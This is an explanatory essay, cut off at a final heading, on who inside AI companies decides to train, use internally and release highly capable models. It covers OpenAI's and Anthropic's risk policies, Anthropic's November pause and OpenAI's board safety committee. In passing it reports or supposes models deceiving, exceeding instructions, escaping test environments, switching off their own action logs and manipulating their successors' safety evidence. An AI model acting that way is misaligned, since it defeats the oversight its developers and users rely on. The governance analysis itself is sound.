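# Who Decides Whether an AI Developer May Train and Deploy Superintelligence

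## The decisions that need an owner

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The companies with a chance of building it are frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general AI models. A developer that gets close will have to settle who may approve the work, who may stop it, and who may overrule a stop. Governments claim part of that power, but much of it still rests with people inside the companies, under ordinary company law and the companies' own safety policies.

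It is tempting to treat this as one decision, to build the system or not. In practice a developer makes at least four, often weeks or months apart and on different evidence:

1. Whether to start a training run, the computation that produces or further improves a model. A run often lasts weeks or months.
2. Whether to continue the run when warning signs appear, such as a model breaking out of its test environment.
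3. Whether to use the model internally, for instance to write code or do AI research, before the public has it (or without the public ever getting it).
4. Whether to release it, meaning to make it available to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safeguards in a similar way, between research, internal deployment and external deployment. Continuing a training run deserves its own place on the list because the decision does come up. On September 29, 2026, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI had paused training of its newest models after a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

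### Whether one approver can own all four

Whoever approves a training run has no model to test yet, so they must rely on forecasts, the record of earlier models and a plan for containing the new one. The decision is not urgent, since a week of discussion adds little time to a run that lasts months. A committee with outside members could make this decision reasonably well, provided it specifies in advance which results would end the run.

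A committee that meets every quarter can't respond in time to problems during a training run. The alarm may come at night, and the evidence will be incomplete. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can resume after a mistaken pause and usually lose only time and money spent on computing. That is a reason to let many people stop a run but only a few restart it. OpenAI has gone further by making the stop automatic. A flagged process halts if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The decision to restart still needs an owner, and whoever knows the run best is usually also the most eager to finish it.

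Internal use is different because nobody outside the company is watching. The people who benefit are the developer's own researchers, so the head of research is a poor choice for sole approver. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its policy for assessing catastrophic risk, warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about those successors' safety. There may also be no obvious moment of decision. A model under test in January could be writing half the company's code by March without anyone having approved that use.

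The decision to release a model is made with the best evidence about it and under the most pressure. The chief executive is well placed to weigh customers, rivals and risk together, but has often made promises that a delay would break. How much a mistake matters depends partly on the form of release, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose files it has published for download.

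OpenAI's rules assign different decisions to different people. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on deployment. For training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines would give senior reviewers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, individual vetoes over the run. OpenAI is still putting this into practice. Together, the two sets of rules would let a head of safety block a training run but give that person no veto over the release of the resulting model.

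There is still a case for having one person own all four decisions. That person would carry knowledge from one decision to the next and couldn't blame anyone else for a gap. Anthropic comes close to this, since its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide on both development and deployment. A run that nobody thinks they own is probably worse than one whose owner has a conflict of interest. But the worry about gaps mostly supports having one person keep track of all four decisions, rather than make them.

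### Advice, approval, veto, delay and override

A decision right is a written power to approve, block, delay or advise on a stated decision. In practice, these powers differ most clearly when the holder does nothing. An override is a decision to proceed against a safety recommendation or objection, and somebody has to hold the power to make one.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder stays silent |
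|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give a view that the decision-maker may ignore | The work goes ahead |
| Approval | Allow the work to go ahead | The work waits |
| Veto | Block work that others want | The work goes ahead |
| Delay | Hold the work for a fixed time | The work goes ahead |
| Override | Proceed despite an objection | The objection stands |

A veto's usefulness depends on what its holder knows and when. Managers can weaken it, without changing the holder's formal power, by sharing information late or leaving things out. Requiring approval before a launch is less vulnerable to this, because the people who want the launch have to ask for it.

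The table omits rights to be briefed because they don't give anyone the power to stop a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report (the company's periodic account of the dangers of its models), then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that can elect a majority of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. In ordinary cases, a director who objects to the report has to use some other power to oppose it.

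An advisory body can also have less power than it appears to. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, assesses risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it, so the group has no right even to delay a decision. The board may reverse leadership's decision afterwards.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a company which lets a panel make binding decisions must specify whether, and under what conditions, it can override them. As one option, they suggest that the company's directors could do so by the same voting majority as the panel. They also point out that a contract with an outside panel cannot physically stop a company from ignoring the panel, and that the worst legal consequence of doing so is liability for breach. A developer that expected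 to earn billions from a model might well pay the damages and go ahead.

The power to change the rules sits above all of these decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows the standard process. The chief executive, whose decisions the framework governs, therefore also decides what it contains, subject to the board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

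Both companies have used this power recently. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The first dropped a commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, reasoning that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Even if Anthropic's reasoning is right, such changes are a problem for anyone whose power to stop training or deployment depends on a threshold that someone else can move.

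OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest risk level. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was therefore revising the rules at about the time it was deciding how they applied to its most dangerous model so far.

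### Who appoints and who dismisses

Company law supplies the powers that these policies leave unstated. In an ordinary company incorporated in Delaware, as many large American businesses are, the directors manage the company or oversee the people who do. They appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders elect the directors, can usually remove them, and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but have no general power to order management to hold back a product. The chief executive runs the business with whatever authority the board delegates, which normally includes hiring and firing staff.

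*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual arrangement at startups, in which venture capital firms take seats on the board, often hold most of the votes, and can veto certain significant corporate actions. Through the board, they also influence who runs the company. Under this arrangement, a training run needs no special consent unless the company's documents or its board require it.

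Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that directors of such a company must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by its activities, and a stated public purpose. This duty legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't specify when they should do so or who can stop a launch. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for striking the wrong balance.

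Every other power depends on the power to appoint and dismiss, because each person in the chain can replace the next. If the chief executive can dismiss the safety officer, the officer's veto lasts only as long as the chief executive allows. Schuett and colleagues make the same point about internal panels, which senior management or the directors can disband at will. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and, for one-year terms, its members. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, but its published framework contains no rule that would prevent it from disbanding the team.

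Anthropic's trust and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI were both set up to change who is at the top of this chain. But even at the top, legal power may not be enough to decide the outcome. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

### Six more weeks of tests

Suppose a developer has promised customers a new model on March 1. On February 20, its safety team reports that the model switched off the log of its own actions in a few tests, and asks for six more weeks to find out why. The head of sales replies that the contracts carry penalties and that a rival plans to launch in April.

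If the team can only advise, the chief executive can read the memo and launch on March 1 without breaking a rule. If the team can delay a launch by two weeks, it can move the date to March 15, but four weeks of testing will still remain. If the head of safety has a veto, the launch waits until she lifts it, someone overrides her, or the chief executive replaces her. If a board committee must approve the launch, the head of sales has to make the case for it, though probably with slides that management prepared. If the directors have only a right to be briefed, they receive an email on February 27 and the launch goes ahead unless they find another way to intervene.

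The head of sales has a valid point, which safety staff can be slow to concede. More tests are nearly always possible, and the team asking for them does not bear the consequences of the delay. So the head of safety ought to state which result would satisfy her, or six weeks may become twelve. The risk of open-ended testing is also the best argument for letting somebody override her.

Meanwhile, the company's own engineers may have been using the model since January. If the model does switch off its logs, letting it work unsupervised on the company's code for six weeks could be more dangerous than launching it. A team that controls only the release could secure a six-week delay without reducing that risk.

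A written plan would have to answer at least these questions, preferably before anyone promises a date:

- Who says yes to each of the four decisions, and who steps in when that person is away or has a conflict of interest?
- Who can stop the work, for how long, and does it stay stopped while people argue?
- Who can restart a paused run, and on what evidence?
- Who can override an objection, and must that person give written reasons?
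- What is the escalation path, the fixed route by which a worried engineer reaches someone with power to act, and how many hours does it take?
- What must the approver see, and who supplies it besides the team that wants approval?
- At what point does testing a model inside the company become using it?
- Who appoints, pays and can dismiss each person with a role in the plan?
- Who can change the plan, and does a change apply to a decision already under way?

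### The approver for a superintelligent system

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names an approver, in its main risk policy, for a system that it would itself call superintelligent. The word appears in neither document. (This result is for those two companies and does not extend to Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.)

Both policies have a category that would presumably cover such a system. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's nearest category is the Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework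 gives no one a special power to lift the halt, so the decision falls by default to the chief executive or a delegate, and the board can reverse it.

Anthropic's nearest threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. Crossing it triggers an outside review if the company also withholds important parts of the public Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still give approval, with the same exception for the board and trust.

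A reader can infer from this who would probably decide, but neither company has written that it wants these people to decide about superintelligence. The inference also depends on policies that the companies can revise. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing left unclear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

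OpenAI has since addressed the subject more directly. According to ai-today.org's summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a company post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it.

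## The chief executive decides on expert advice

If OpenAI or Anthropic came close to superintelligence under today's rules, the chief executive would probably decide what happened next, after hearing from the company's safety experts. There is a serious case for this arrangement, although critics often treat it as a gap in the rules. Anthropic provided some of the best evidence supporting the arrangement in November 2026.

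### Why one executive might decide well

A decision to delay a model depends on test results, customer contracts, available computing power, rivals' progress and what officials have said in private. The chief executive may be the only person who sees all of this. Directors see what management puts in the board papers. A safety team may know a model thoroughly but not know that a rival will release something similar next week.

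The chief executive can also act within hours, and it is clear afterwards who is to blame for a bad decision, whereas people who share a decision can blame each other.

The strongest argument for letting the chief executive decide is probably that a chief executive controls the company's people and machines, although this argument gets less attention. A committee with a veto can stop a launch, but it can't assign forty engineers to find out why the model misbehaved, or give them the computing power that the launch would have used. A chief executive can do both in a morning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, describes a plan to monitor more of the written reasoning of the company's models. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring would take about 20% more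 computing, which a committee with only a veto could not have allocated.

The chief executive has full information only if staff report bad news, which they may hesitate to do because the chief executive sets their pay. Having one accountable person helps only if someone else can dismiss that person.

### OpenAI's advisers and what they can approve

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the latest full version, on April 15, 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework when it rated Astra in September 2026, but it still linked to its page on version 2, so that version is the best guide to the rules that applied to the model.

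The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

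Staff test a model against these thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI, the group may recommend deployment, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

The group has the power to approve only the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a given capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI uses them to set its thresholds, so the group influences what counts as dangerous before anyone is arguing about a launch date. When the company is considering a particular model, the group can only advise.

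Astra shows how much the final judgement matters. OpenAI has to halt development of a Critical model only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Taken literally, the rule ends the halt once the company has written down what adequate protection would look like, although the separate rule about safeguards during development still applies. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive or a delegate decided whether the specification was good enough. OpenAI announced Astra's rating and the stronger safeguards for its release in the same post.

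### Anthropic's two signatures

At Anthropic, the equivalent decision centers on the Risk Report. Section 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, sets out the procedure. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the internal feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, along with any outside comments that are available. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy as a result. (The board and the trust hear afterwards, except in the unusual case where they must also approve.)

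It is not fully clear whether the chief executive and the officer must both agree. Anthropic writes that the two "will make the ultimate determination", and it separately lists approving development and deployment decisions among the officer's duties. The natural reading is that both must approve. The officer would then have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because a report could not go further without the officer's approval. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, so a chief executive who wanted to go ahead could argue that the final decision was his.

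The policy also does not specify who appoints the officer, how long they serve, or who may dismiss them. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". In most companies, the chief executive controls staff appointments, and so may have chosen the other signatory. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, held the post. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan also has a founder's stake in the company and a chief scientist's interest in seeing the next model trained.

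Employees also act as a check. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and they are free to object if the public version misleads. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received the complete report. Anthropic restricted access because some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely. That is reasonable, but it leaves fewer people able to tell whether the two signatories judged the evidence fairly.

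Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each launch. Between reports, it can start using a model internally and explain later how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions may cover these decisions, but the policy doesn't list which ones are relevant.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

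The policies that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 also keep these decisions inside the company. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance council must find the safety case adequate before general release of any model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, senior decision-makers review risk findings from internal and outside researchers, and the company stops developing a model whose critical risks it cannot reduce. xAI's Risk Management Framework assigns particular risks to named "risk owners" among its staff. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 texts are a better guide to each company's approach than to its exact rules in December 2026.

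The companies differ more in who could remove the person in charge. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds shares with ten votes each, which give him about 61% of all votes, so he can elect and remove directors without other shareholders' support. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, but neither is chief executive, so the chief executive can't use those votes to keep his job.

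| Developer | Who decides under the published policy | Who can replace the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, a majority of which the trust can elect |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils (2025) | Alphabet's management, under a board that the two founders can elect |
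| Meta | Senior decision-makers (2025) | A board that the chief executive's own votes elect |
| xAI | Management, with an owner for each risk (2025) | A board that the chief executive's own votes elect |

The argument from accountability largely fails at Meta and SpaceX, because the chief executive could replace the directors if they voted to dismiss him. Courts, regulators and employees who threaten to leave can still constrain him somewhat, but they can't appoint someone else if his judgement becomes unsafe, as a board normally can.

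### The promise Anthropic withdrew in February

Until February 2026, Anthropic's executives were bound by the company's own promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it feared pausing alone while careless developers continued. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

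The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. It does still promise to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
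- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither situation is likely to come up often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to be sure that no competitor will catch up soon. The second situation requires strong evidence about the safety work of every relevant rival, including secretive ones. The ordinary case lies between the two, with several companies close together and some of them careless, and the policy leaves that decision to the executives. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which a chief executive could do without any policy.

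Anthropic's reasoning can be put in numbers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the commenter RogerDearnaley supposed that very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then reduce the chance of a good outcome. The figures are only illustrative, and the conclusion also depends on how likely Anthropic is to get there first. If it has a one-in-three chance, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. That gain disappears if Anthropic's presence makes everyone else hurry and lowers the chance by seven points whoever builds it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured Anthropic's chance of being first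 or how much its presence lowers the chance of a good outcome, and the company's own executives have to estimate both.

Critics think the estimate is too generous. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence draws others into the same pursuit, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks this works less well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some of them say that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. These critics object to Anthropic's whole strategy more than to the wording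 of the February policy.

Anthropic can fairly defend withdrawing the promise openly, which was more honest than misleading the public with a promise it expected to break. But the timing supports the critics, because Anthropic gave up the constraint when it began to think the constraint might soon apply. The constraint never firmly bound the company's executives, since they could remove it at that point.

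### The delay in November

Nine months later, Anthropic paused on its own anyway. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.) His two main reasons were to better secure the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve its alignment, roughly how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had happened prompted the decision.

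He also reassigned people. In recent months, dozens of technical staff had left the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 others are now making the same move, including several of the most senior people who build the company's models. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches.

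The third measure limits internal use. After Anthropic trains a model that surpasses its previous best, it will wait 14 days before using the model to help research more capable successors. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He would like the law to require roughly 60 to 90 days. Few developers have announced any fixed wait of this kind. Constantin notes that the rule came a few weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

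These steps cover three of the four decisions a developer has to make: starting a training run, using the model internally and releasing it. They also came with the staff needed to fix the problems. It is hard to imagine a board committee or an outside reviewer doing both, and this is the best recent support for leaving such decisions to an executive.

The sources don't describe how the decision was reached. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes "We recently decided" without saying who "we" are. Under the policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make such a decision, but neither Lotz nor Nolan mentions a recommendation from the officer or a vote by the board. The decision could have been a formal finding that the company's safeguards fell short, or Amodei's own judgement that his colleagues went along with. The difference matters for superintelligence because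 a formal procedure, unlike his judgement, could remain after he leaves.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the pause is real either. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a sham would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. He may be right, but the whistleblower would have to know the original schedule, which Anthropic has not published.

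The delay doesn't quite contradict the company's February argument, because a developer with a lead of a few months might lose only part of that lead in six weeks. But competitors did not stop. According to Constantin, the day before the announcement Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. If the pause has to run well past January, Anthropic will face the situation it described in February, and its policy does not specify what it should do then.

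### A judge with a stake in the answer

The main objection to this arrangement is that the person who gains most from going ahead also judges whether it is safe. A chief executive's wealth, reputation and job security all tend to grow with the company's success. Governments do not let a drug company's chief executive approve the company's own drugs, however sincere the executive is.

Anthropic's record is some evidence that a chief executive does not always go ahead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) covers nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. For instance, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks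 the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

But Amodei drew up the list himself, in reply to a critic. A company announces the delays it chose and rarely mentions the ones its safety staff asked for and didn't get. Nobody can work out how often an executive gives way to a good objection without knowing about both. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't see.

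The November delay is also a weaker test of self-sacrifice than it looks. Model weights are among the company's most valuable property, so an owner who cared only about money would want to secure them too. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly after a weekend of unconfirmed rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, investors evidently did not object to the pause, and Amodei did not have to choose between safety and the share price that day. A harder test would be a longer delay while the shares were falling and a rival was about to take the lead.

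Money may not be the main source of bias. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, Afterimage, guessed that Amodei thinks the risk of catastrophe would be very low if his own company reached superintelligence first. That is speculation, but a founder who believed this would see every delay as a danger to the world as well as to his shareholders. He could be completely sincere and still be the wrong person to judge. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if he keeps that promise, the company would stop only if the people who believe most strongly in the project changed their minds.

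Replacing the chief executive with another insider would not solve this. Senior researchers and safety officers usually own shares too, and many joined because they believe in the company. It would help more if experts determined whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards met the standard, and the chief executive decided how to respond but could not change the experts' findings. OpenAI takes a small step towards this by letting the Safety Advisory Group approve threat models, and Anthropic does so by showing the full Risk Report to 200 employees. Executives at both companies still decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

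The advantages of executive control apply mostly to stopping work. Speed matters when a run is going wrong, and moving a hundred people onto security is useful while the work is on hold. Restarting is rarely as urgent, and getting a second approval adds little delay if the company has already waited six weeks. The November delay is therefore much stronger evidence for letting a chief executive stop work alone than for letting one resume it alone. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining, and the only test Amodei has announced is whether the company is satisfied.

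## A nonprofit board committee can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards for a model or halt its release, even if the chief executive thinks the model is safe enough. The committee is a small group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. In agreements with two state attorneys general, OpenAI has promised that the committee will keep this power. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from those agreements and one day of court testimony.

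### Directors without shareholders

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, which at OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. If they think a release is too dangerous, they can refuse it without having to show that the refusal was worth the lost profit. At an ordinary company, a director who blocks a profitable product has to answer to the shareholders who elected her. Shareholders' interests count even in a public benefit corporation.

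The committee's power to halt a release partly solves the problem of a chief executive judging his own project, and it leaves him free to move engineers onto whatever worried the directors. Directors are also better placed than a regulator to see confidential test results early and to question the researchers who produced them.

State attorneys general could also, in principle, enforce the directors' duty by taking them to court over a premature release, a risk few boards face. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the company, the attorneys general could in principle intervene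 if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

But a duty to the mission doesn't require a director to be cautious. It removes one bad reason for approving a risky release and leaves several others, some of them quite good. A director can approve one in good conscience if she believes that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, or that a new model will speed up medical research. She might even reason that the mission needs revenue.

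### From advice to approval

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, and said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's work.

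Altman left the committee within four months. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined OpenAI's board and the committee while Altman was still a member. In September Kolter became chair of the committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) called an "independent Board oversight committee". The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests before major releases, and they could, "along with the full board", delay a launch until their concerns were addressed.

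That wording left it unclear whether the committee could act without the board. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's authority to delay a release but did not mention the board. The board had defined the committee's powers in a written consent dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has never published.

The attorneys general became involved because OpenAI wanted to restructure. In December 2024 it proposed that a new public benefit corporation should run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in areas such as health and education. After discussions with the two officials, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, and Delaware announced matching conditions the next day. These are the clauses that matter most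 for a release:

- **Only the mission counts.** On safety and security issues, the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule covers the committee's decisions and also those of the company's own board.
- **The committee can go beyond the thresholds.** It may require safeguards, or stop a release altogether, even for a model that the company's own risk thresholds would let through.
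- **The committee has an approval right.** The foundation and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over company actions that relate to safety and security, consistent with earlier practice.
- **The chair sits only on the foundation's board.** He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors regularly receive, plus anything more they get about safety.
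- **A second director must also sit only on that board.** OpenAI had one year from the restructuring to arrange this.

The committee's most valuable power is probably that it can act even when a model hasn't crossed a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive decides on changes to the framework, subject to the board, so a committee limited by the thresholds would depend on where he set them. Suppose a model has switched off its own logs in a few tests, as in the earlier example of a March 1 launch, but falls below every danger level in the framework. The committee could still insist on six more weeks of testing, or allow the launch only for customers who keep their own logs.

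In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that OpenAI can no longer withdraw those powers quietly. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The foundation must also notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, but this only gives the state time to object. Abolishing the committee's power to halt a release would plainly break the agreement, though narrowing it slightly might not.

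It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee vetoes it. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that it needs approval, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive makes the decision and the board's committee oversees it. The contract presumably specifies which applies.

### Two formal requests

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review of OpenAI's compliance with the agreements, quotes the May 12 transcript, in which Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked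 for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also testified that there had been no pushback.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee has an effect. It carries more weight than a company statement would, because he could have faced a perjury charge for lying. His mention of a "final review" also suggests that the company does wait for the committee before releasing models, whatever the contract requires. Informal delays may matter more than formal ones, because a director can delay a release with a weak safety case by repeatedly asking for data, without a confrontation.

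However, the testimony leaves out most of what anyone would need to judge the committee. Kolter did not identify the models, and outsiders don't know how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The lack of pushback may mean that management accepts the committee's authority, as it should, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused management little difficulty.

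OpenAI's most public cancellation so far doesn't settle this either. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

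Management may have dropped the model on its own, leaving the committee nothing to halt, or because it expected the committee to refuse, in which case the committee influenced the outcome without acting. The public explanation fits both accounts. It is also unclear how closely the committee examined the first Astra model, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity and released in early September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that the committee has the final say on such releases. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents, and that OpenAI had not responded when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach.

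### Nine people on both boards

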